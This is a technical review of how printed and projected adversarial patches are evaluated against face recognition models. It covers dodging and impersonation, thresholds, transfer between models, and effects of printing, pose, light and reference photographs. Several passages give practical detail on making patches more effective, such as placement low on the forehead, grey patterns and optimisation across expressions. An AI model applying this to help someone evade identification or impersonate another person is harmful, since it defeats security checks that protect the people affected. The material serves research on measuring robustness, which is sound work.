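# Testing printed adversarial patches against face recognition under real capture conditions

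## How face recognition decides, and what a printed patch tries to change

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a face recognition model misjudge who is wearing it. Researchers find the pattern by optimisation, using a program that repeatedly alters the colours and keeps the changes that push the model's output towards the wrong answer. They print the result on a wearable item such as an eyeglass frame, a forehead sticker, a hat or a face mask, then film the wearer and score the footage. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 papers from 2016 to 2024 on attacks that change the scene in front of the camera rather than the digital image. The most common result in those papers is an attack success rate, which is hard to interpret without knowing what the system does with a frame of video, what number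 it computes, and where the line between accept and reject comes from.

### From a video frame to an embedding

A detector first marks a box around the face, and a further step locates landmarks, often four or five points on the eyes, nose and mouth. The software uses these points to shift, rotate and scale the image so that the features sit in standard positions, and then crops it. The recognition model runs on the cropped image. Du, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Elements of End-to-end Deep Face Recognition*, call these stages detection, alignment and representation, and point out that weakness in any one of them limits the whole system. This matters for patch tests because a bad crop can lower the similarity score whatever the pattern looks like. Many deployed systems also run a liveness check, meant to catch photographs and masks.

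The model outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face for comparison. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026), an essay arguing for the abolition of face recognition, gives the sizes for a typical modern system. A surveillance frame holds about 2 million pixel values. The system uses five landmarks to align the face, and the aligned crop has 12,544 pixels (112 by 112). The model turns this crop into an embedding of 512 numbers, and comparing two embeddings produces a single number.

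No single number in the embedding stands for nose length or eye colour. Developers train the model on photographs labelled by person, adjusting it until embeddings of the same person lie close together and embeddings of different people lie far apart. The trained model also works on people who were not in the training photographs. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) describes two phases of use. At enrolment, the system stores an embedding from a reference photograph, and at recognition, it compares a new face with what it has stored.

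### Cosine similarity and the threshold

The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and higher means more alike. For example, with embeddings of two numbers instead of 512, the wearer's reference photograph might give (4, −3), and a photograph of the target identity, the person the patch should make the wearer resemble, might give (3, 4). Both vectors have length 5, and 4×3 + (−3)×4 = 0, so their similarity is 0. If a patch moves the embedding of the filmed wearer to (5, 0), its similarity is 20/25 = 0.8 to the wearer's own reference and 15/25 = 0.6 to the target. Some papers use squared distance instead. For embeddings scaled to length 1, that equals 2 − 2*s*, where *s* is the cosine similarity,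 so it carries the same information, but lower means more alike.

Scores between photos of different people cluster around zero. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) tested a large recognition model on photos of more than 90,000 people. The median score between different people was about 0.001 or less, and 99% of such scores were below about 0.11.

To turn a score into a yes or no, the system needs a threshold τ: at or above it, the two images count as the same person. Operators usually derive τ from a false accept rate (FAR), the share of comparisons between different people that the threshold would wrongly accept. Dai and colleagues use the term false match rate. For a target rate α,

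$$\tau(\alpha)=\min\{\tau : \mathrm{FAR}(\tau)\le\alpha\}$$

Testers set the threshold by scoring many pairs of different people, sorting the scores and counting down from the top. With a million pairs and a target of 1 in 10,000, the threshold is the 100th highest score. With a target of 1 in a million, it is the highest score, so it depends on a single pair. Dai and colleagues measured thresholds of about 0.20 at 1 in 10,000. At 1 in a million, they measured 0.34 or 0.53. The higher figure came from a test set that excluded the people they had flagged as present in the training data.

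A stricter threshold rejects more same-person comparisons. On that cleaned test set, with no patch involved, the share that fell below the threshold rose from 1.65% at the 1-in-10,000 threshold to 19.14% at the 1-in-a-million threshold.

All this describes verification, which compares one face with one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks. Identification searches a gallery of enrolled people for the nearest match. Kim and colleagues distinguish closed search, which assumes the person is in the gallery and ranks the candidates, from open search, which also applies a threshold to the best match so that it can reject strangers. Each person added to the gallery gives a stranger another chance to score high, so NIST (2019), the US standards agency, writes its rate of missed identifications as a function of the number of people enrolled and the threshold. The technology is very accurate on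 good photographs. Kim and colleagues cite a miss rate of 0.13% for searches that match border photographs against a gallery of 12.4 million.

### Dodging and impersonation

Write *w* for the embedding of a frame that shows the wearer with the patch on, *r* for the embedding of the wearer's reference photograph, and *t* for the target's. In verification the two possible goals of a patch are

- dodging: *s*(*w*, *r*) < τ
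- impersonation: *s*(*w*, *t*) ≥ τ

In identification, dodging succeeds when another person's gallery entry scores higher than the wearer's own, or when the wearer's entry scores below the threshold of an open search. Impersonation succeeds when the target's entry scores highest in the gallery and reaches the threshold, if there is one.

One goal can succeed without the other. The toy vectors from above, with a threshold of 0.5, show three ways a patch might turn out:

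| Embedding with patch | Similarity to wearer's reference | Similarity to target | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 | fails | succeeds |
| (4, 3) | 0.28 | 0.96 | succeeds | succeeds |
| (−3, −4) | 0.00 | −1.00 | succeeds | fails |

The patch in the top row would unlock the target's phone, but it would fail against a gallery containing both the wearer and the target, because the wearer's own entry still scores highest. The same footage can therefore count as a success or a failure depending on the task.

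Impersonation is usually harder than dodging. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, the 2016 paper that introduced printed eyeglass frames as an attack, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues argued that it should take less change to a face to get it mistaken for anyone else than for one chosen person. The distribution of scores suggests why. Strangers score near zero, so almost anything that spoils the embedding lowers *s*(*w*, *r*), which is what a dodging patch needs. An impersonation patch has to raise *s*(*w*, *t*) from near zero to the threshold, and spoiling the embedding doesn't help with that.

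*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of eyeglass-shaped patches pasted onto digital photographs. The tests used three recognition models (ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet) and two commercial services. Patches optimised on ArcFace achieved dodging more often than impersonation when tried on other systems. On FaceNet, they achieved dodging in 94% of image pairs and impersonation in 46%. On Aliyun, one of the commercial services, they achieved dodging in 99% and impersonation in 17%.

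There were exceptions, though. When patches optimised on CosFace with the same method were tested on ArcFace, dodging succeeded in 54% of pairs and impersonation in 66%. The threshold probably contributed. Xiao and colleagues chose the threshold for each model that best sorted 6,000 labelled pairs, without fixing a false accept rate, and a lenient threshold makes impersonation easier and dodging harder.

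### Source models and tested models

A program optimises the patch against a source model. The tested model, which may be a different one, then scores the patch. In a white-box test, whoever makes the patch has the tested model's architecture and parameters and can calculate which colour changes will help. In a black-box test, they have neither. They can send images to the tested model and use the scores it returns, or optimise the patch on their own source model and hope that it transfers to the tested model.

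Patches optimised against one face recognition model work much less often on others. With one standard optimisation method, the digital eyeglass patches of Xiao and colleagues achieved impersonation in 99% of pairs on ArcFace, their source model. The same patches succeeded in 31% of pairs on CosFace, 23% on FaceNet and 4% on Aliyun.

In *FACESEC*, a 2021 framework for testing robustness, Tong, Chen and colleagues varied the attacker's knowledge in finer steps. Against a classifier built on FaceNet, digital stickers achieved dodging in 1% of images when the attacker knew nothing about the model or knew only its training photographs. The rate rose to 92% when the attacker knew only the architecture, and to 100% when the attacker knew both. A success rate therefore means little without the names of both the model attacked and the model used to design the patch.

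A black-box attack can be optimised and tested on the same model. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) built a grey forehead patch for dodging by sending about 10,000 queries to ArcFace and using only the scores. They then tested it on both ArcFace and FaceNet, which had played no part in the optimisation. Both tests are black-box, but only the FaceNet figure is evidence that the patch transfers to another model.

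### Why a digital success leaves the question open

In a digital test nobody prints anything. Software overwrites part of a photograph:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=(1-M)\cdot x+M\cdot P$$

Here *x* is the photograph, *P* the pattern, and *M* a mask that equals 1 inside the patch area and 0 elsewhere. The equation assumes that the colours reach the model exactly as computed and that the rest of the face stays unchanged. Kaznacheev and colleagues also pasted their digital patch at a fixed position on faces that they had already detected and aligned. A worn patch is printed and then photographed through a lens, and it moves with the head. The detector and landmark finder also have to work with the patch already in the image.

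Sharif and colleagues could fool a model every time by changing a photograph across the whole face by an average of only 1.7 per pixel. However, printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, which would obscure such a small change. This is one reason why wearable attacks make strong changes to a small region.

Patches with strong colours can also fail when worn. In digital tests on two models, every impersonation attempt with the eyeglass patches of Sharif and colleagues succeeded. Three of the researchers then wore printed frames in front of a camera, each with one target per model. Across the six pairings of wearer and target, the model assigned 100%, 100%, 88%, 88%, 16% and 16% of the images to the target. When the researchers also required the model's confidence to reach a threshold, the two 16% pairings fell to zero and the two 88% pairings fell to 75%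 and 48%.

Tong and colleagues test what they term "physically realizable" attacks, which use patches that someone could print but that exist only as pixels. They reason that a worn patch faces more constraints than a digital one, so robustness to digital patches is a lower bound on robustness to worn ones. This argument holds for the best patch anyone could make, but not for the measured success rate of one particular patch, which could be higher when worn than in the digital test.

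The forehead patch of Kaznacheev and colleagues succeeded digitally in 80.7% of pairs on ArcFace and 86.4% on FaceNet, using LFW, a standard collection of photographs of 5,749 people. When ten people wore the patch on video, the ArcFace rate fell to between 63% and 66% of frames, depending on the lighting, while the FaceNet rate rose to between 92% and 96%. The digital and worn rates are only loosely comparable, because the first counts pairs whose similarity dropped below a threshold and the second counts frames that the model misidentified when searching a gallery.

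### From eyeglass frames to face masks

This literature starts with the 2016 eyeglass frames, which a recent survey, *Face De-Identification* (2026), credits with founding the whole approach. Unlike the models described above, the ones the frames fooled were classifiers, which assign every image to one name on a fixed list. The largest had a list of 2,622 celebrities, but Sharif and colleagues could not use it to test worn frames because the wearers were not on the list, so it would have misidentified them with or without the frames. They retrained it into two smaller classifiers, one for 10 people and one for 143, with themselves included.

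The tests with people wearing the frames took place in a room without exterior windows, at a fixed distance from the camera, with 30 to 50 images in each session. Dodging succeeded in 80% to 100% of images. Against the ten-person model, one wearer reached that range only with larger frames, after the standard frames had failed in every image.

Those results reflect the systems of their time. A classifier with ten names and no threshold assigns one of the ten to any face, so the chosen target only has to outscore nine other names. Sharif and colleagues saw a hint of this in their digital tests, where impersonation success fell to about 92% against the 2,622-person model. They guessed that the regions the model assigned to other people lay between some of the wearers and their targets.

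Later work changed both the objects and the models. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) reported more robust eyeglass frames in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*. Kaznacheev and colleagues describe how other groups put patterns on a hat sticker, the forehead and a fabric face mask, which lowered ArcFace's average similarity score by 0.554 on one set of celebrity photographs. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) lists 3D-printed face coverings and projected light among the newer physical attacks. Training sets also grew, from 10,000 people in 2014 to 2 million in 2021 according to Kim and colleagues, and the models trained on them produce embeddings for people who were not in the training data.

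Newer systems are not always harder to fool. Tong and colleagues tested digital eyeglass patches, made without any knowledge of the tested model, against both kinds of system. Dodging succeeded in 13% of images against a 100-person classifier built on FaceNet, and in 54% when FaceNet compared embeddings against a threshold. For VGGFace, an older model, the figures were 23% and 79%. Part of the gap may come from the definition of success, since another person must score highest to fool a classifier, while in verification the score only has to fall below the threshold.

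## Capture conditions: printing, fit, pose, light and camera

A patch starts as an optimised image file, which is printed on paper or cloth and worn on a curved, moving face. It then passes through a lens and usually a video encoder before the model scores the aligned crop. Each step changes the pattern, and testers have some choice about how to handle each change. If they fix a factor, such as by using one lamp at one distance, others can repeat the test, but the result holds only for that setting. If they vary one factor on a schedule and hold the rest constant, they can measure how much it matters over the range tested. If they leave it free, as when a wearer walks past a camera, they get a success rate for a more lifelike mix of conditions but can't tell which of them helped or hurt the patch.

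| Factor | What it changes in the image | To fix it | To vary it on a schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer and ink | Colours, fine detail | One printer, one setting | Same file on several printers |
| Material | Colour, gloss, stiffness | One paper or fabric | Same pattern on paper and on fabric |
| Bending and placement | Shape of the patch, part of the face it covers | Measure from the eyebrows, leave the patch on between recordings | Shift it by set distances, or take it off and put it back |
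| Head pose | Visible area, perspective | Seated wearer, frontal camera | Set camera angles or head turns |
| Expression | The uncovered face, the skin under a sticker | Neutral face | A list of expressions |
| Light | Brightness, tint, shadows | One lamp, no windows | Measured levels or colours |
| Distance and lens | Pixels across the patch, perspective | One camera at a marked distance | Several marked distances |
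| Exposure, focus, white balance | Clipping, blur, noise, colour | Manual settings | Several manual settings |
| Compression | Fine detail, especially in colour | Best quality the camera offers | Re-encode the same footage |

### Ink, paper and pixels

Printers can't reproduce every colour in an image file, and the camera shifts the printed colours again. Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, measured both changes together for PadvFace, their method for making forehead stickers. They printed a chart of 512 colours, photographed it from 50 cm, and trained a small neural network to predict the photographed colour from the original. For one sticker, the mean squared difference between the file and the photographed print was 0.014 on a scale where colours run from 0 to 1, a typical error of about 12% of the range. Running the file through the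 network first reduced the difference to 0.006, or about 8%.

Building this correction into the design helped slightly when people wore the stickers. For three wearers with dodging stickers, it lowered similarity to their own reference photographs from 0.29 to 0.22, from 0.38 to 0.32 and from 0.19 to 0.16. Without a sticker they scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the uncorrected stickers already caused most of the drop. Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, stuck a rectangle of printed paper to a hat. They left out the usual penalty on colours that printers reproduce badly because it had no influence in their experiments.

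The printing material seems to make little difference, at least for a large patch. In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) printed the same dodging pattern on a paper mask and a fabric mask, and 30 people walked down a corridor in each. The system recognised them in 4.61% of the frames with the paper mask and 5.72% with the fabric one, compared with 53% for an ordinary blue mask. Zolfi and colleagues attributed the small gap to the printer, which reproduced the colours less accurately on fabric. A mask covers much of the face, though, and material may matter more for a small sticker.

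Most of the detail in a patch file never reaches the model. The PadvFace sticker is 900 pixels wide in the file, but the whole aligned crop is 112 pixels wide, so the sticker shrinks at least eightfold. Patch designers therefore often add a term to the optimisation that favours smooth colour transitions. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Pixels to Reality* that smoothing matters less for a patch on a phone screen, because it isn't printed. Yet when five volunteers held the phone near the mouth in front of a commercial face recognition camera, smoothed patches succeeded in 56% of trials and unsmoothed ones in 48%. A difference of ten trials out of 125 is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that the camera loses fine detail even when the display keeps it.

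The devices also affect how much effectiveness a pattern loses. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, projected impersonation patterns onto faces with a portable projector and photographed them with a phone. The projector compressed the pattern because its physical resolution was lower than that of its input signal, and its brightness didn't rise evenly with the input. The photographs also contained moiré, false stripes caused by the mismatch between projector and camera. The table gives the average similarity to the target identity for five people, before and after projection, with patterns optimised on the tested model.

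| Tested model | Grey pattern, digital | Grey pattern, projected | Colour pattern, digital | Colour pattern, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MobileFace | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| FaceNet | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

Each digital score is the best of five images and each projected score the best of three photographs, so the loss in a typical photograph could be different. Jiang and colleagues favour grey patterns because colour conversion degrades them less. Grey scored higher than colour after projection on all three models, but it also scored higher before projection, and on MobileFace it lost slightly more than colour did. Kaznacheev and colleagues saw a similar advantage in a purely digital test, where allowing colour in their forehead patch lowered its success rate on ArcFace from 80.7% to 70.1%. Part of the benefit of grey therefore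 probably comes from easier optimisation.

Designing the pattern for the projector recovered some of the loss. On a white plastic head, the basic grey pattern reached a similarity of 0.69 on ArcFace after projection. A version made of coarser blocks reached 0.71, and a version that accounted for the projector's colour response reached 0.74. The gains were larger on FaceNet (0.66, 0.73 and 0.76) and almost absent on MobileFace. These numbers don't transfer to print, because projected light adds to the colour of the skin while ink covers it. Print tests also lose colour and detail, and each result is specific to one combination of printer, paper and camera.

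### Bending and placement

A flat sticker becomes a curved one as soon as someone wears it. Komkov and Petiushko modelled the bend as a parabola,

$$z = a x^2$$

where *x* is the horizontal distance from the middle of the sticker, *z* is how far that point curves out of the flat plane, and *a* sets how tight the curve is. The length along the curve stays the same, so the sticker looks narrower from the front. If a forehead curves like a circle with a radius of 8.5 cm, a sticker 13 cm wide looks about 11.8 cm wide, and its ends face about 44° away from the camera.

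Komkov and Petiushko first photographed each wearer with a blank white sticker on the hat, worked out the sticker's curve and tilt from the photograph, and optimised the pattern for that shape with small random variations. The same photograph could serve as a record of fit, but only for that wearing, because a hat sits a little differently each time.

Small shifts in a patch's position can change its effect considerably. Kaznacheev and colleagues trimmed their digital forehead patch from different sides and found that removing the lower edge, just above the eyebrows, almost eliminated its effect, while trimming the top made little difference. Komkov and Petiushko likewise got better digital results the lower they placed the sticker, so they had their wearers pull the hat down to the eyes. If a patch rides up by a centimetre, a tester may blame the pattern for a problem of fit. Keeping the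 patch in place between recordings allows a cleaner comparison of light or pose, but testers can measure the effect of ordinary placement error only by taking the patch off and putting it back.

### Pose and distance

When a head tilts back, a forehead patch takes up less of the image. Komkov and Petiushko found that similarity to the wearer stayed below 0.2 when the head leaned forward and gradually rose as the head came up. Sharif and colleagues tested their later eyeglass frames across about 13° of nodding, 17° of turning and 4° of sideways tilt, according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022). Kaznacheev and colleagues let people move their heads naturally within 15°.

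*Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) tested rotated printed patches against an object detector. The patches still worked when turned up to about 40° away from the camera in either direction, but they failed when rotated more than 20° within the image plane, like a picture hanging crooked. Face recognition should be less sensitive to in-plane rotation when the whole head tilts, because alignment rotates the face upright before the model scores it. Alignment does not straighten a sticker that sits crooked on the forehead.

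Testers can vary the viewing angle by asking wearers to turn their heads, which is natural but hard to repeat, or by moving the camera. If the lamp is fixed, turning the head also changes the shading on the face, but moving the camera doesn't.

Distance mainly determines how many pixels the patch gets. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes controlled tests of printed patches 24 cm square at different distances and viewing angles. The effect was strongest at 1 to 1.5 m. A much smaller face patch would need its own measurements. For faces, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *EAP*, printed patches on a compact photo printer and photographed them with a phone's front camera at several positions, one of them long-range. They report example pictures with confidence scores from five commercial services. Such pictures can show that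 an attack is possible at a given distance, but not how often it succeeds.

### Light, exposure and compression

Describing the light as "bright" or "dark" tells the reader little unless the tester also reports the camera's exposure settings. With automatic exposure, a camera compensates for a dim room and the image gets noisier. Schack and colleagues instead fixed the exposure and varied the room light from 4 to 61 lux. Dimming the light made little difference to the patch's effect. When the image became so bright that pixels reached their maximum value, the detector performed as if the patch weren't there. Brightening a digital image of the patch had no such effect. The test used objects on a table, but the same should happen with faces, since pixels at their maximum value carry no pattern for any model to detect.

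Coloured light was even harder to imitate in software. The printed patch failed under lamps ranging from blue to magenta. Schack and colleagues trained a small network to find the digital colour adjustment that best matched a photograph taken under coloured light. On the matched pair, the detector's accuracy score was 0.40 for the real scene and 0.14 for the digital copy, so the simulation made the patch look far more effective than it was. Testing a patch under coloured light therefore requires real coloured lamps.

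Video encoders discard fine detail, and most store colour at a lower resolution than brightness. The effect of this compression is easier to study because testers can record once at high quality, re-encode the footage at several bit rates and score every version. The wearer, pose and light are identical across versions, so any change in the score comes from the encoding.

### Recording from a rail

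Zheng and colleagues designed their test around repeatable head angles. Each of the ten wearers first sat still for four videos without a sticker, one each with a happy, sad, neutral and open-mouthed face. An iPhone 12 recorded each video from 50 cm away for 3 to 5 seconds, at 1920 × 1080 pixels. The researchers used one random frame from each video in the optimisation. They then printed the stickers, each 13 by 5.8 cm, on a Canon printer, and the wearers put them on their foreheads.

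For the test itself the wearer sat 50 cm from a cross-shaped rail that carried the camera up, down, left and right. The view changed by up to 5° to either side and 2° up or down. A ring lamp, also 50 cm away, lit the face in a room chosen to keep out daylight. Each wearer recorded six videos per sticker:

- three with a neutral face, under dark, normal and bright light
- three under normal light, with a happy, sad and open-mouthed face

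The researchers took about 35 frames from each video. They also recorded six matching videos of each wearer without a sticker, and compared all the frames with a neutral reference photograph of the wearer or, for impersonation, of the target. They tested ArcFace, which was also the source model.

Light and expression never changed at the same time, so the design can separate their effects but doesn't test them together, as when someone smiles in dim light. The angles are also narrow, since a person glancing at a door handle turns further than 5°.

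The detailed results for light and expression cover three wearers per table. The figures below are for dodging stickers that Zheng and colleagues optimised on neutral faces only. Each cell gives the wearer's similarity to their own reference, first without a sticker and then with it.

| Expression (normal light) | Wearer 4 | Wearer 7 | Wearer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.83 / 0.50 | 0.95 / 0.44 | 0.93 / 0.50 |
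| Happy | 0.80 / 0.41 | 0.94 / 0.40 | 0.90 / 0.51 |
| Sad | 0.66 / 0.29 | 0.93 / 0.43 | 0.79 / 0.47 |
| Mouth open | 0.78 / 0.47 | 0.91 / 0.45 | 0.82 / 0.65 |

Expression affected the scores a lot for two wearers and hardly at all for the third. When wearer 4 looked sad, the score fell by 0.21 with the sticker and by 0.17 in the bare-face video, so most of the change came from the face. When wearer 9 opened their mouth, the bare-face score fell and the score with the sticker rose. This narrowed the gap between the two scores from 0.43 to 0.17, so the expression did weaken the patch.

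Changing facial expression could also weaken impersonation. When wearer 7 impersonated wearer 8, the sticker raised the similarity to the target from 0.20 to 0.37 with a neutral face, but only from 0.18 to 0.22 with a sad face. For the two other pairs, a happy or sad face made little difference.

Light had a smaller effect. Across the three brightness levels of a frontal ring lamp, the scores with these dodging stickers changed by 0.02, 0.06 and 0.07 for the three wearers, and the impersonation scores changed by at most 0.05. The test did not include side light, coloured light or sunlight, so these results apply only to the frontal lamp at those levels.

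Zheng and colleagues also optimised stickers over all four expressions and over simulated changes in brightness and contrast. These stickers did better in every light and expression tabulated. For dodging, average similarity across the expressions fell from 0.42 to 0.30, 0.43 to 0.35 and 0.53 to 0.48. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that modelling the variations makes stickers more robust. But the new stickers improved by nearly as much on neutral faces in normal light (0.12, 0.06 and 0.04), so they may simply be stronger patches. The test also used the same people and the same four expressions as the optimisation, so it doesn't show how well the stickers would work on other expressions, such as a frown or a yawn.

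### 5,880 images against 128

Zheng and colleagues describe their evaluation as the largest of its kind, with 5,880 images against 128 for AdvHat. Ten people aged 5 to 36 each posed for four AdvHat photographs, taken from the front in even light: one plain, one with a hat, one with a blank white sticker and one with an adversarial sticker. Four of them each posed for 22 more, in 11 pairs with and without the adversarial sticker. Eight pairs covered combinations of head tilts and turns, and three covered different lighting. Of the 128 photographs (40 + 88), only 54 show an adversarial sticker.

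The 5,880 PadvFace images come from 168 videos of 35 frames each. That is 46 times as many images as AdvHat has, but only about 1.3 times as many separate recordings or photographs, and neighbouring frames of a short video are nearly identical. Zheng and colleagues also count about 35 poses in their test and eight in AdvHat's, but their 35 are within a few degrees of each other, while AdvHat's eight are deliberate head movements.

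In the front-facing photographs, only one of the ten people wearing AdvHat stickers had a similarity above 0.2 to their own reference. Most scores fell by more than 0.5. The two that fell by less belonged to children under ten, whose scores started lower. Similarity was higher in the photographs with varied poses and lighting, though the stickers still lowered it. Komkov and Petiushko call this second test set "crucially small" and say only that they believe the attack withstands head rotations that keep the sticker visible.

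### A screen on a cardboard figure

Even a seated wearer moves a little, and nobody puts on two stickers in exactly the same place. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, avoided both problems by fixing a digital screen to life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They could then switch patches without touching the figure or the camera, and they showed a blank screen and random noise for comparison. They filmed from 2 to 9 m, at up to 45° to either side and up to 20° above or below.

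The patches were meant to hide a person from a detector entirely. Their effect tended to weaken with distance, but it spiked sharply at some distances. Bagley and colleagues suspect that losses during imaging and changes in the ambient light were responsible. Since pose, clothing and placement couldn't have caused the spikes, a single recording at each distance would be an unreliable basis for a curve even if the subject stayed perfectly still. Detection also became less reliable with distance when the screen was blank, so every distance needs its own comparison without a patch.

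To test face recognition, testers could put a small screen on the forehead of a cut-out, compare dozens of patterns in an identical position, and repeat the comparison at every angle. They would need a reference photograph different from the one on the cut-out, because using the same photograph would make the match score without a patch unrealistically high.

However, a flat figure leaves out much of what makes faces difficult. When it turns, the picture gets narrower, but the nose doesn't hide a cheek and the shadows don't move. Its expression doesn't change, and the screen doesn't bend. The screen also gives off its own light, so it stays bright when a lamp is dimmed, whereas a printed patch darkens with the face. Results about light level therefore wouldn't carry over to print. A system with a liveness check might also reject the cardboard before comparing identities. The method can rank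 patterns under fixed geometry, but it can't measure how often a person wearing one would get past a camera.

### Tight control and free movement

Bagley and colleagues also tested one of their own patches and an earlier one by another group on real people. They decided that they couldn't compare the scores frame by frame, because the poses in the two videos only roughly matched. The main drawback of letting people move freely is that a difference in scores may come from how they walked rather than from the patches.

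A second drawback is that recognition itself becomes less reliable. In the corridor test of Zolfi and colleagues, the system recognised people in only 75% of frames when they wore no mask. An unadjusted dodging rate would include some failures that would have happened without the patch. Free movement also changes several things at once. Kaznacheev and colleagues had their ten wearers walk towards a camera in 60-second videos, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace compared them with a gallery of celebrity photographs and misidentified them in 66.6% of indoor frames and 71.6% of outdoor frames. Daylight may have made the patch more effective, but the background and the walk probably differed too.

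Tightly controlled capture conditions can bias a test for or against the attacker. Uniform lighting and sharp images make a face easier to recognise. *Adversarial Camouflage* tested patterns on real faces under such conditions and describes these conditions as harder for the attack than ordinary photographs. The patterns moved typical scores towards the threshold, often without causing an error, although several participants reported that their phones wouldn't unlock while they wore a pattern. A fixed test can instead overstate a patch's effectiveness if the designer optimised the patch for the same distance, lamp and four expressions that the test uses.

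The rail is better for comparing two patches or finding out whether light matters more than expression. Estimating how often a patch works in a corridor requires recording someone walking down it, preferably several times and with the patch put on afresh each time. Testers can recover some control afterwards by estimating head angle, face size and brightness for every frame and comparing only frames that match. This works only where the recordings with and without the patch overlap in those conditions. If the wearer looked down in every recording with the patch and straight ahead in every one without it, matching frames cannot separate the effect of the patch from that of the pose.

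## Measuring similarity to the target identity

For an impersonation patch, the basic measurement is the cosine similarity between the embedding of a filmed frame and a reference embedding of the target identity. If a recording yields *n* usable frames with embeddings *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, and *t* is the reference, the usual summary is the mean:

$$\bar s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(w_i,t)$$

The tester still has to choose the photographs used to compute *t*, the software that crops the faces, and the threshold, if any, that turns the score into a decision. Each choice can change the result by more than the difference between two competing patches.

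### One photograph or several

The simplest reference is a single photograph of the target. A common alternative is a template, the average of the embeddings of several photographs. Averaging raises the score slightly. If there are *k* photographs with embeddings of length 1, and every pair of them has similarity ρ, the similarity to the template is

$$s(w,\bar t)=\frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} s(w,t_j)}{\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}}$$

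With five photographs and ρ = 0.7, the denominator is about 0.87. A frame whose average similarity to the separate photographs is 0.30 then has a similarity of 0.34 to the template.

The threshold also has to change with the reference. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, measured this on the IR152 recognition model, holding the false accept rate at 1%. With one reference photograph, the threshold was 0.228. Averaging the scores against nine photographs lowered it to 0.103, because a stranger who happens to resemble one photograph rarely resembles all nine. Taking the best of the nine scores raised it to 0.322, because a stranger then had nine chances to match.

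The content of the reference photographs also affects the similarity score. Zolfi and colleagues built two templates for each person, one from ordinary photographs and one that also included copies with a face mask drawn on. Faces with a plain blue mask scored 0.40 on average against the first template and 0.55 against the second, while scores for bare faces fell from 0.73 to 0.68. The researchers optimised their patch against the first kind of template and scored it against the second, which made the test harder.

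### A reference that helped to make the patch

An impersonation patch may resemble one photograph of the target more than the target's face in general. In the PadvFace test, Zheng and colleagues scored the footage against a neutral photograph from the session in which they collected images for making the stickers. Their equations use the same symbol for this photograph and the one that guides the optimisation, so they seem to have used one photograph for both optimisation and scoring.

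Some geometry shows how much this could matter. Let *a* be the photograph used in the optimisation and *b* another photograph of the same person. If the part of the wearer's embedding that doesn't point towards *a* is unrelated to *b*, then

$$s(w,b)\approx s(w,a)\,s(a,b)$$

Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, ran digital dodging attacks on 3,000 celebrity photographs, ten each of 300 people, and their results fit this rule quite well. They compared a clean photograph with its own attacked copy and with attacked copies of nine other photographs of the same person. In one setup the attack barely changed the images, and the scores were 0.99 for the same photograph and 0.47 for the others, so *s*(*a*, *b*) was about 0.47. In another, a strong attack lowered the same-photograph score to −0.58. The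 rule predicts −0.27 for the other photographs, and the measured average was −0.25.

Suppose a person filmed wearing a patch scores 0.46 against the photograph used to optimise it. A second photograph from the same camera and room might have a similarity of 0.92 to the first, and the wearer would score about 0.42 against it. The score would be about 0.32 against a passport photograph with a similarity of 0.7 to the first. It is therefore cleanest to keep at least one photograph of the target out of the optimisation and score the wearer against that.

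Taking the reference photograph with the test camera also affects the similarity score. The bare faces in the PadvFace test scored 0.92 on average against their own reference photographs, compared with 0.47 for assorted celebrity photographs. The two groups used different versions of ArcFace, but similar pose, light and lens probably explain much of the gap. Strangers may also look more alike when they share a camera. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that different people's embeddings were more similar when the model received whole photographs, and attributed this to shared background and framing. An aligned crop removes most of the background but keeps the lamp's colour and the lens's blur. Nobody in these studies measured how much that adds to an impersonation score. A tester can roughly estimate it by scoring the bare-face footage against two photographs of the target, one from the test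 camera and one from elsewhere.

### Level and change

The level of similarity determines whether a system accepts the wearer. To see what the patch contributed, the tester subtracts the wearer's bare-face score against the same target:

$$\Delta=\bar s_{\text{patch}}-\bar s_{\text{bare}}$$

The ten impersonation pairs tested by Zheng and colleagues show how far the two can diverge. Each wearer had one target from the same group of ten. The scores come from frames with a neutral face in normal light. The AdvHat column gives the researchers' results for the same pairs with that older sticker method.

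| Wearer → target | Bare face | AdvHat | PadvFace | Rise with PadvFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 2 → 3 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
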